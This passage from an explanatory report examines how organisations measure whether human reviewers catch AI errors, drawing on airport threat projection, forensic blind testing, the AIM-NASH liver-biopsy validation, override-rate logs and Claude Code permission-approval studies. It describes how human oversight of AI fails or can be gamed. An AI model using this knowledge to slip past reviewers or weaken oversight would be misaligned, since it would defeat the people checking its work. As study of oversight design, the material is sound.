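Planted threats may also be easier to find than real ones. In *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that a third of the images did not look realistic to screeners. Buser and colleagues could compare detection of planted and real threats because the airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted threats were also better at finding the real items. Those who scored one standard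 deviation higher on planted threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones. Planted errors can therefore show who is better at detection, or whether a department is improving, even when they overstate how much it catches.

Testers can reduce this gap by planting errors that the model itself made during validation, though this collection will lean towards errors that somebody was able to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, proposes measuring any remaining gap by dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses. If a physician missed 45% of the AI's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio would be 1.5, showing the company that its planted errors were too easy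 to catch. The ratio is still a proposal, and calculating it requires a very thorough check of the AI's output to find the AI's own errors.

Screeners' scores at the airport rose so much over the four years that the test became less useful for distinguishing between them. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. Reviewers talk to each other, so a department can probably use each invented study only once.

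The airport's system also has the flaw of counting only catches. It could not measure the false alarm rate because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, and the system did not separate these rejections from mistaken reports of a threat. A company could more easily measure its reviewers' false alarms because it knows which statements in a test file are right.

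### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

People who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* reports anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop their other work to concentrate on test samples. In a 1977 study, laboratories produced both false positives and false negatives more often on samples that looked like routine submissions than on samples they knew were tests.

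The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves the city's police, hides test cases among its real ones, as described in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). A quality team separate from the laboratory invents a suspect, an address and an offence, prepares evidence such as a blood sample with a known amount of alcohol, and submits it through the police property room. By 2018 the team aimed for test cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework. It kept the fakes out of national records by, for example, using staff members' fingerprints under false names only in a local database. The officer named on the request knew about the test, so that a call from an analyst would not give it away.

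Between 2015 and 2018 the laboratory completed 901 of these test cases, all satisfactorily, and analysts recognised 51 as tests. Some were recognised because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Reviewers could recognise a planted error in an AI summary just as easily, for instance if the testers spelled a drug's name differently from the AI.

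The perfect score did not mean that every mistake was caught. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drug package. The laboratory added a further check, but the case still counted as satisfactory because a drugs case passed if the analyst reported the expected substance. Similarly, a company that scored its physicians only on whether they had corrected the planted dose could fail to notice that they had overlooked the omission of a death.

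The testers can also be wrong. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality team had contaminated the sample while preparing it, so the analyst was right. Testers of AI review should likewise recheck every apparent false override, in case both experts overlooked a mistake.

Houston's firearms section shows how to score a reviewer who cannot decide. Its examiners judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases, and they may answer "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 test cases, many deliberately difficult. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 comparisons, including 74% of the comparisons of items from different guns.

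The laboratory does not count "inconclusive" answers as errors, because damaged bullets may not carry enough information for a verdict. That is reasonable, but it means an examiner could avoid errors by always answering "inconclusive". A company should likewise let its reviewers refer hard questions to a specialist, but it should count referrals separately from catches so that reviewers can't score well by referring everything.

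Neuman and colleagues warn that a test made up of hard cases will not reproduce the rate of inconclusive answers in ordinary work. A company has to choose between hard errors, which show where reviewers begin to fail, and a representative sample, which is better for estimating residual error. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, the Houston programme should eventually provide an error rate for each discipline as the laboratory practises it.

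### Trust, cost and repetition

Reviewers may resent an employer that plants mistakes in their work. FDA staff once searched the agency's network for a guidance document that Elsa had invented, and a planted one could waste just as much of their time. Staff might also start to assume that real errors were planted and stop reporting them.

Houston was open about the programme but concealed which cases were tests. Analysts who correctly identify a test receive a Starbucks gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. Analysts who spot a test must also explain what gave it away, which helps the quality team make better ones. The programme also gives analysts evidence of their competence to cite in court. Hundl and colleagues still describe winning the support of staff, police and prosecutors as one of the biggest challenges.

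Trust also depends on what the employer does with the scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, but 20 results per reviewer are too few for a company to do this fairly. The company can instead use the scores to improve the work. If most physicians miss omitted adverse events, the way the company presents the summaries is a more likely cause than faults in individual physicians.

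Knowing that some errors are planted may make reviewers more careful with all their work, and this benefit is one reason airports plant false threats. But the scores then describe reviewers who expect tests, so a company that stopped testing could not assume that its detection rate would stay the same. Planted errors may also make reviewers less careful. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system has indicated that it contains no planted image. Similarly, a physician who has found the planted error in a summary might relax and miss a real one.

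Most of the cost is labour. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. Copying an AI summary takes almost no work, but experts have to check every statement in it before the testers can plant errors, and assembling several hundred correct statements could take them weeks. That much work is hard to justify for a tool that tidies meeting notes, but much easier to justify for one that sets the order in which a physician reads side-effect reports.

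It is also unclear how often to repeat the test. In their paper on compliance, Langer and colleagues raise the possibility of retesting after an AI update or a change of personnel, and note that this adds complexity. An update is a particularly good reason to retest, because errors collected from the old model may differ from the ones reviewers now have to catch.

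## How are people, AI and the two together compared?

A test with planted errors shows how many of the AI's mistakes a reviewer catches, but not what the reviewer would have done without AI or whether the final decisions are better than the AI's own. To answer those two questions, testers need to have people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI judge the same cases, then score all the decisions against one reference standard.

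Suppose physicians working alone correctly classify 74% of a set of side-effect reports, the AI 85%, and physicians who see the AI's answers 83.5%.

| Comparison | Difference in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +9.5 points | How much the AI helps the physicians |
| Team against AI alone | −1.5 points | How much the physicians' review adds |
| Team against the better of the two | −1.5 points | Whether combining them beats using only one |

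The AI's developer could truthfully advertise the first result. A company that tells a regulator its physicians are a safeguard needs the second result, which here shows that the physicians made the AI's output slightly worse. A study that compares only people with and without AI can't reveal this.

### Multi-reader, multi-case studies

The FDA has long used a design of this kind for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists (the readers) read the same set of images with and without the software. The agency's 2012 guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology recommends this design. Researchers often measure performance by the area under the curve, the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen image with disease more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without it.

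The study has to sample both readers and cases because the company wants to know about future radiologists and future patients. Some readers gain more from the software than others, and the software helps more with some images than with others. If σ_R is the standard deviation of the gain between readers, σ_C the standard deviation between cases and σ_E the remaining variation, then with *R* readers and *C* cases

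variance of the average gain = σ_R²/*R* + σ_C²/*C* + σ_E²/(*R* × *C*)

The table uses invented values of 5, 30 and 40 percentage points for the three standard deviations.

| Readers | Cases | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 3.3 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.4 points |
| 15 | 200 | 2.6 points |
| 15 | 600 | 1.8 points |

With five readers, the standard error can't fall below 2.2 points however many images they read, because the study has sampled only five people. An analyst who treated the 1,000 pairs of readings in the first row as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.6 points. A gain of 4 points would then look statistically significant, but with the correct standard error of 3.3 points, it could easily be due to chance.

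In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case both with and without the AI. Because the readers and cases are the same in both conditions, differences in readers' strictness and image difficulty largely cancel out. To balance the effects of practice and fatigue, half of the readings can start with AI and half without. The FDA's guidance recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between the two sessions, so that readers forget the images.

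Four weeks may be too short for regulatory documents, because reviewers tend to remember an error they have found. Testers could instead give the AI to one group of physicians and not to another, but they would need more physicians, because differences in ability between the groups would no longer cancel out. Or they could ask each physician for an answer, show them the AI's answer, and then ask for a final one. This needs no washout, but it makes physicians form their own view first, which they may not do at work.

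The main comparison in these imaging studies is usually between readers with and without the software. A developer may try to show that aided readers are better than unaided readers (superiority) or not worse by more than a set margin (non-inferiority). Neither result shows that aided readers do better than the AI alone.

### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

If physicians answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, testers can see where the team's result comes from. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong (*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, 2023). These invented counts for 200 reports produce the percentages in the opening example.

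| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Reports | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 129 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 1 | 11 |

The physicians switched to correct advice in 28 of 40 cases (70%) and resisted wrong advice in 9 of 18 (50%). Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. A single rate of agreement with the AI would not separate these two abilities.

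The detection rate, unlike the second measure, covers all 30 reports that the AI got wrong. The physicians ended up with the right answer on 10 of them, a detection rate of 33%. On 12 of the 30, they had not known the answer at first, so resisting the AI would not have been enough to get those right. Their false override rate was 13 out of 170, or 7.6%, mostly because they stuck to wrong first answers.

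By these counts, the physicians would have been correct on 188 reports, or 94%, if they had always sided with whichever first answer was right, their own or the AI's. They could have beaten the AI this way because the two often made mistakes on different reports.

Resistance to wrong advice is hard to measure precisely. With only 18 relevant cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% rate runs from about 29% to 71%, and a more accurate AI would leave even fewer of them. The measures also require a first answer to compare with the final one. Quality staff who approve an AI-drafted procedure usually have no draft of their own, so testers would have to ask them for one or use the detection and false override rates instead.

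### AIM-NASH and the liver biopsy

One regulatory tool, AIM-NASH, has published results for people, AI and the two together. The tool, from the Boston company PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Pathologists grade fat (steatosis) and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring (fibrosis) from 0 to 4. The scores help determine who can enter a trial and whether the drug has worked.

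The EMA accepted AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist in *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), its first qualification opinion on an AI-based method. The FDA then qualified the tool in December as its first AI drug development tool (FDA, 2025). In *A New Path Forward*, PathAI calls the product AIM-MASH AI Assist and says the FDA's qualification covers enrolment in phase 2 and 3 trials and the assessment of trial outcomes for accelerated approval.

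FDA describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation" because they look at the whole slide and the AI's scores before accepting or rejecting those scores. In the workflow that EMA assessed, however, a pathologist accepts any AI score within one point of their own. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the scores differ by two points or more. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's score stands. Pathologists can also reject a slide because the sample is poor or shows signs of another disease.

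The phase 3 trial of the drug resmetirom counted an improvement of one fibrosis stage as a success, provided that the patient's overall disease activity score did not get worse. A pathologist who saw such an improvement would still have to accept an AI score that showed no change, if the AI was only one stage off. If the AI gives a ballooning score of 1, no pathologist's score can be two points away, so no pathologist can reject the AI's score as wrong.

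The rule is meant to reduce individual bias and inconsistency, which are a problem in scoring these biopsies. When pairs of pathologists scored the same slides without AI, their weighted kappa for inflammation (a kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement) ranged from −0.05 to 0.47. If every pathologist could adjust the AI's score by a point, much of this inconsistency might return.

### What the pathologists' review added

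PathAI's clinical validation used 1,501 biopsy cases from three drug trials. Two panels set the reference standard, each scoring about half of the slides. Each panel had two expert pathologists and a third to break ties. Eight pathologists scored slides without AI, with at least three readings per case. Six pathologists reviewed the AI's scores, with one final reading per case. The developers also compared the AI's own scores with the panels'. The table gives the weighted kappa between each arm and the reference standard, as reported by EMA.

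| Feature | Pathologists alone | AI alone | Pathologist with AI | Team minus AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.002 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.003 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 | 0.001 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.017 |

Pathologists working with the AI agreed with the panels much better than unaided pathologists did on inflammation and ballooning, and about equally well on steatosis and fibrosis. The study aimed to show that the team was no more than 0.1 worse than unaided pathologists, and it did. But the AI alone also met that margin on every feature, and almost all of the team's improvement came from the AI.

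The team did noticeably better than the AI only on fibrosis, and even there the confidence intervals overlap. Part of that difference may come from which slides each arm scored, since the AI's fibrosis result covers 1,452 slides and the team's covers 1,429. If the slides missing from the team's result were hard to score, leaving them out could have raised its kappa. Recognising that a sample is unfit to score is a useful part of the pathologist's work, but kappa doesn't measure it.

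The pathologists could have changed the results very little under the one-point rule. They differed from the AI by one point on 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points on between 0.27% (steatosis, roughly 4 slides) and 1.83% (fibrosis, roughly 26 slides). Even if every rejection had replaced a wrong fibrosis stage with the right one, the share of correct stages would have risen by less than two percentage points.

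According to EMA, AIM-NASH agreed with the panels on fibrosis in 63.5% of cases, compared with 54.1% for pathologists working alone. More than a third of AIM-NASH's fibrosis results therefore differed from the reference standard, though many of these may have been borderline cases on which another panel would have agreed with the AI.

The study allows a comparison between the team and the AI, which many studies of human-AI teams do not. But it measures the value of review under a rule that ignores one-point differences. To find out what pathologists could add with more freedom, the developers would need a fourth arm in which pathologists could change any score. Having the same people work with and without AI would also help, since each feature had only 86 to 216 slides that the same pathologist had scored both ways.

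With AI, pathologists who reviewed the same slide agreed almost perfectly. On 79 slides, the weighted kappa for inflammation was 1 for every pair of pathologists. Such agreement is expected when everyone starts from the same score and may reject it only for a large difference. Consistency is still valuable in a trial, because a scorer who is equally strict before and after treatment can measure a change that inconsistent scorers would obscure.

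Unaided individuals may also be the wrong group to compare with the team. EMA expects one pathologist with AIM-NASH to replace a panel of three, so it considered agreement with panels more relevant than comparison with individuals. In an exploratory analysis, PathAI combined the unaided readings of each slide into a panel score. The AI-assisted readings agreed with the reference panels slightly less well than this second panel did, though still within the 0.1 margin. A sponsor could reasonably accept that in order to need fewer pathologists, but it is a weaker result than outperforming the average individual.

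FDA says it based its decision on the finding that AI-assisted readings were about as close to expert consensus as individual pathologists' readings were. This compares pathologists using the AI with pathologists working alone. It supports using the tool, but it is not evidence that pathologists catch the tool's mistakes.

### When do teams beat both members?

Across many tasks, teams of people and AI have usually done better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

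The average combines two opposite patterns. Where people alone were more accurate than the AI, the team outperformed them by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the team fell 0.54 short of it. One explanation is that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, improving an AI until it outperforms its reviewers could cause their review to make decisions less accurate.

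Teams also did worse on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, than on creating content such as text. Few of the experiments involved creating content, so they are limited evidence that a language model would help staff draft procedures. The experiments also predate current models, and many used members of the public rather than professionals. They support the conclusion that adding a person does not automatically improve an AI's decisions, but they are weaker evidence of how much FDA reviewers would add.

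Evidence from healthcare is similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of human-AI teams. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other. Qian does not report the size of these effects.

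A team of people and AI can also be worthwhile without being more accurate than people alone. In a randomised study of screening cancer patients for trials, also described by Qian, people with AI were as accurate as people who read the charts by hand, and much faster. The speed is a good reason to give staff the AI, but this comparison doesn't show whether their checks improved on its answers.

Most of this research took place in laboratories. Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025), in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, warn that laboratory findings often don't hold in clinics, where staff face time pressure, distractions and varied patients.

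### What an average can hide

A team can be very accurate on average and still miss the errors that matter most. Suppose an AI misclassifies 50 of 1,000 side-effect reports, and 5 of those 50 concern deaths. One physician corrects 40 of the 45 less serious errors but only 1 of the 5 involving deaths. Another corrects 25 of the less serious errors and all 5 involving deaths. If neither changes a correct classification to a wrong one, the first physician's final accuracy is 99.1% and the second's is 98.0%, yet most companies would prefer the second physician.

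A multi-reader study can report results for each kind of error, but rare kinds may appear only a few times unless testers add more cases of them. In the AIM-NASH study, the reference panels assigned fibrosis stage 0 to fewer than 1% of slides. Pathologists working with the AI met the 0.1 margin for fibrosis overall, but not for separating the two earliest stages from the rest. On that task, their kappa was 0.042 below that of unaided pathologists, and the confidence interval extended to 0.129 below.

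AIM-NASH scored fibrosis about as accurately overall as unaided pathologists, but its errors were different. It was better at identifying patients with fibrosis stage 2 or 3, a group that many trials want, and worse at excluding everyone else. Its agreement with the panels was 9.3 percentage points higher for patients in that group and 8.6 points lower for those outside it. A trial that used it would probably enrol more patients in total, including more who did not qualify.

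A result is also specific to the model and group of users tested. EMA limits its opinion to the current locked version of AIM-NASH and to slides from one type of scanner, and major changes might require a new qualification. PathAI had already made three later changes that it classed as low risk, and it checked two of them on a limited number of slides. Such a check tests the AI's scores but not the pathologists' review of them.

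All the validation data came from the United States, and EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future validation. The pathologists in the validation studies were specialists with 4 to more than 30 years of experience. A sponsor that gave the same version of the tool to pathologists who rarely see liver biopsies could rely on the results for the AI alone, but would have to measure again how well the pathologists and the AI perform together.

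## What can records of everyday review reveal?

A test with planted errors covers a few days of a reviewer's year. Records of everyday review can cover the rest, because software can log what reviewers change, how long they take and which source files they open. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish correcting a single AI output from monitoring combined results over days or weeks to prevent future harm. A quality manager would need such records for that monitoring. They take little effort to collect and describe real work, but they seldom include the correct answer to compare with the reviewer's decision.

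### Override rates

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. In the symbols of the residual-error formula,

override rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

A log that only counts changes cannot separate good corrections from false overrides. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Reviewer | Detection rate (*d*) | False override rate (*f*) | Override rate | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
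|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | about 4% | 50 | about 30 |
| B | 20% | 3.1% | about 4% | 50 | about 69 |

A removes 20 errors overall and B adds 19, but their override rates are the same. The formula leaves out failed corrections, which would also appear as overrides in a real log.

Trends in override rates are just as ambiguous. If A's override rate fell to 2.2%, the AI's error rate might have dropped from 5% to 2%, which would leave about 18 errors per 1,000 outputs after review. Or the AI's error rate might still be 5% and A might now catch only 25% of its errors, which would leave about 47.

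An override rate near zero is a warning only if the company knows the AI's error rate from another source, such as a recent validation on the same kind of file. The share of errors a reviewer catches can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer changes 0.5% of its outputs, the reviewer catches at most 10% of the errors. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing at all. That conclusion is fair over several hundred outputs, but an AI that is wrong 2% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors in 50 outputs.

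Records from a child welfare hotline show how much an independent source adds. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls to investigate. A tool gives each call a risk score and labels the riskiest "mandatory", so staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff declined to investigate 34% of these calls. That figure alone could reflect good judgement or recklessness.

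A technical fault had given the tool wrong inputs for some calls, and the researchers could recalculate what the scores should have been. Staff were more likely to override a "mandatory" label by declining the call when the label was wrong, but they still followed 57% of the wrong labels. The recalculated score is an imperfect reference standard because it shows only what the tool should have displayed, not whether the child was safe.

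Reviewers can easily game an override rate. A physician can raise it by rewording a few sentences a day if managers treat a low rate as a sign of carelessness, or lower it by accepting more outputs if managers reward speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that such productivity targets undermine oversight. Logging factual corrections separately from changes of wording would help. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates alongside reviewers' reasons and the time they spend, but notes that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight and that someone should also review individual cases.

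### Approvals in software development

The largest published records of people approving AI actions come from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes. People may read plans more carefully, but the difference could also arise because most of the commands are probably safe and because users can reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach.

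To find out whether people were checking the commands, Anthropic ran a separate study of 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code. Even so, a company could not have told from the 97% approval rate alone whether its users were attentive.

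Logs also omit the reviews that people skip. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the tool's permission requests, either entirely or for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An override rate covers only the requests that remain. A drug company should therefore record how many AI outputs its staff used without any review.

A single signal can also make reviewers seem more complacent than they are. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%, and Anthropic thinks they had changed their strategy. Neither figure measures whether they stopped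 the tool at the right moments.

### Time, files and first judgements

Review time is most informative when it is very short. A scientist who approves a summary of 103 toxicology papers after 40 seconds has not checked it against the papers. A long review time is weak evidence of care, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Review times should be compared only within one kind of task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people adjust their oversight to risk, importance, trust and time pressure, so a quick look at meeting notes may be sensible. Repeated approval may come from fatigue, according to the same study.

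A record of opened files has a similar limit. A physician who never opened the trial report probably didn't check the summary against it. But opening a file takes one click, and even a full reading may not be a competent check. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, though he admitted he wasn't qualified to judge Go code. Other developers judged an agent's work by reading its plan or glancing over its summary of changes, and a log would record all of this as review.

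A company could make the record harder to fake by asking reviewers to note the page of the trial report where they confirmed a dose, then checking some of those pages. At the FDA, a log could also show whether a scientist ever opens files other than those Elsa retrieved through HALO.

Some companies may have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. The record then shows how often the two disagree and how often the reviewer switches to the AI's answer. If a physician disagrees with the AI on 60 side-effect reports and adopts its answer on 58, the AI may have been right 58 times, or the physician may be deferring to it. Reviewing those 58 reports again could show which. Reviewers can undermine this check by looking at the AI's answer first, or by recording a vague judgement such as "possibly serious", which hardly any answer would contradict.

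Written reasons can expose careless approvals if reviewers have to give them when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons in both cases and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The audit matters because a reviewer can paste "checked against source" into every record.

### Errors that come to light later

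If an inspector or a company finds an error months later, that is strong evidence that review failed in that case. The number of errors found this way is much weaker evidence of how often review fails, because it depends on how hard people looked. A department could reduce this number by not looking for errors or by recording corrections as "clarifications".

When hotline staff investigated a call, a social worker visited the family and decided whether to offer services. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff were right to investigate those calls despite the low scores. But nobody visited the families whose calls staff had declined, so the visits could not reveal which children staff had wrongly left out. Similarly, if a company rechecks only the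 side-effect reports that its physicians marked as serious, it will never find a serious report that they marked as trivial.

### Blind second review

To find errors among accepted outputs, the company can have a second reviewer check a random sample of them. In a blind review, the second reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided and preferably doesn't see the AI's answer either.

Tuberculosis laboratories in Ethiopia use blind review to check the people who look for bacteria on microscope slides. *Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking* describes how an expert rereads the slides and a quality officer compares the results. If the results for a slide differ, it goes to a senior expert, and if the two experts disagree, it goes to a third. The final result is the one that two experts agree on. The treating clinician receives any changed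 result, and staff visit the laboratory to find the cause, which might be a poor microscope rather than a poor reader.

How slides are sampled matters as much as how they are reread. For *The Quality of Sputum Smear Microscopy*, researchers drew slides at regular intervals from the laboratories' logbooks, so a laboratory could not offer only its best work. In *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances and its associated factors*, 19 of 33 laboratories had kept no slides, so nobody could recheck their work. The other 14 agreed with the rechecker on 97% of 283 slides, but 7 of the 9 disagreements were positive slides that the laboratories had called negative. A company likewise needs to keep the AI's original output, the reviewer's version and the source files so that someone can recheck the review.

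A company would learn most by rechecking every override and a sample of the acceptances. For example, reviewer A changed about 40 of 1,000 outputs. Second reviewers find that about 30 of those changes were right, then check 200 of the 960 outputs that A accepted and find 4 errors. At that rate, A missed about 19 errors in all 960. The AI therefore made about 49 errors, and A caught 61% of them. But an estimate based on only 4 missed errors is very imprecise, and A's detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 85%.

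Rechecking is laborious when errors are rare. *Tuberculosis Laboratory Diagnosis Quality Assurance among Public Health Facilities* reports 161 reading errors in 39,725 rechecked slides, or about one in 247. Second reviewers also make mistakes. *Performance evaluation of tuberculosis smear microscopists working at rechecking laboratories in Ethiopia* reports that the staff tested misread 20.7% of slides, although most of the errors were minor. If only disagreements go to a third person, an error that both readers miss stays in the record.

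### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers who separately check the same files can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 30 real errors and the other 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If that reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, then the 20 they found are 40% of the total:

estimated total = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

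Together they found 38 different errors (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 9 errors in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 67.

The method assumes that when one reviewer finds an error, the other is no more likely to find it. This assumption usually fails, because some errors are easier for everyone to find than others. Suppose the files also contained 30 omissions that neither reviewer could notice, because both worked from the AI's summary. The reviewers would still find 30 and 20 errors, with 12 in common, so the estimate would still be 50. But the real total would be 80, including 42 that neither reviewer found.

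Less extreme shared difficulty can also make the two-reviewer formula underestimate the number of errors. Ghanem, writing about software, uses the standard result that the chance of two checks both failing is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Imagine 100 errors, half in clear tables and half in dense text. Two reviewers each miss 10% of the first kind and 70% of the second, an average of 40%. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss 16 errors. In fact they both miss 25, and the covariance accounts for the extra 9 percentage points. Each finds 60 errors, with 45 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 80. Since the reviewers found 75 between them, this implies that 5 errors remain unseen, when there are actually 25.

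A company should therefore usually treat the result as a minimum. The exception is when reviewers have very different expertise. If a statistician and a physician look for different kinds of error, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate may be too high. Estimating each kind of error separately reduces both problems, but the company needs enough errors of each kind.

### A proposed set of indicators

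In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem suggests indicators of whether the conditions for effective human review are in place. He proposes them for software security and reports no experiment on whether they predict how many errors reviewers catch. The last column adds ways each indicator could mislead a drug company or regulator.

| Condition | Proposed indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
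| Competence | Planted errors the reviewer catches without help, measured periodically | The planted errors may be too easy |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue | A reasonable median can hide a rush before a deadline |
| Information | Audit of decision records for missing fields | Reviewers can fill every field with stock phrases |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded first; rate of disagreement with the AI | Vague judgements seldom disagree with anything |
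| Vigilance | Planted errors caught over time; override rate compared with the AI's measured error rate | The error rate may come from an older model |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | People in separate departments may rely on the same AI summary |
| Power to stop the AI | Time taken to stop it in drills | Someone still has to notice when to stop it |

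Only the results on planted errors measure detection directly. The other indicators can help explain why detection is poor. If a physician's score drops in the same month that the queue doubles, the company should probably look at the workload before it sends the physician for training.

### When to retest

A new model version is the most obvious reason to retest. Ghanem recommends retesting after any change of model or vendor, or any further training of the model. After Elsa's model changed, the FDA could have tested whether its scientists caught the new model's errors. If the new model made the same kinds of errors as the old one, a small test might have been enough. Ghanem also wants testers to keep the test material secret and replace it regularly.

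New staff need to be tested separately. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the hotline staff had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would resist its errors as well as they did. The department's average could stay high for some time as experienced reviewers left and new ones joined, even if the new reviewers did worse. The company should therefore record results by start date as well as for the whole department.

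A new type of file is the easiest trigger for retesting to overlook, because the model and the staff may not have changed. Physicians who catch errors in summaries of clinical trials may do badly when the company starts using the AI for manufacturing records. The company should test them on those records before it counts their review as a safeguard there.

With enough everyday records, a company can also spot a reason to retest when nothing obvious has changed. A reviewer who normally changes 4% of outputs has about a 23% chance of changing 2 or fewer of the next 100, but a fall to 20 changes in 1,000 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The company would then need to recheck the AI's error rate and give the reviewer some planted errors to find out whether the AI has improved or the reviewer has stopped checking.

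## What makes a reviewer better at catching AI errors?

When a test shows that a reviewer misses AI errors, the employer has to decide what to change. A training course, the obvious choice, will not help a physician who cannot open the laboratory results or has only three minutes to read them.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a company physician checks an AI summary of adverse events in a drug trial. The summary correctly states that three participants had mild, temporary rises in liver enzymes. But one of them also had high bilirubin in the same week, and the two results together can be a sign of serious liver injury. The bilirubin results are in a different file, and the AI did not connect them to the enzyme results.

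Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees an AI effectively only if they meet four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the outcome. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

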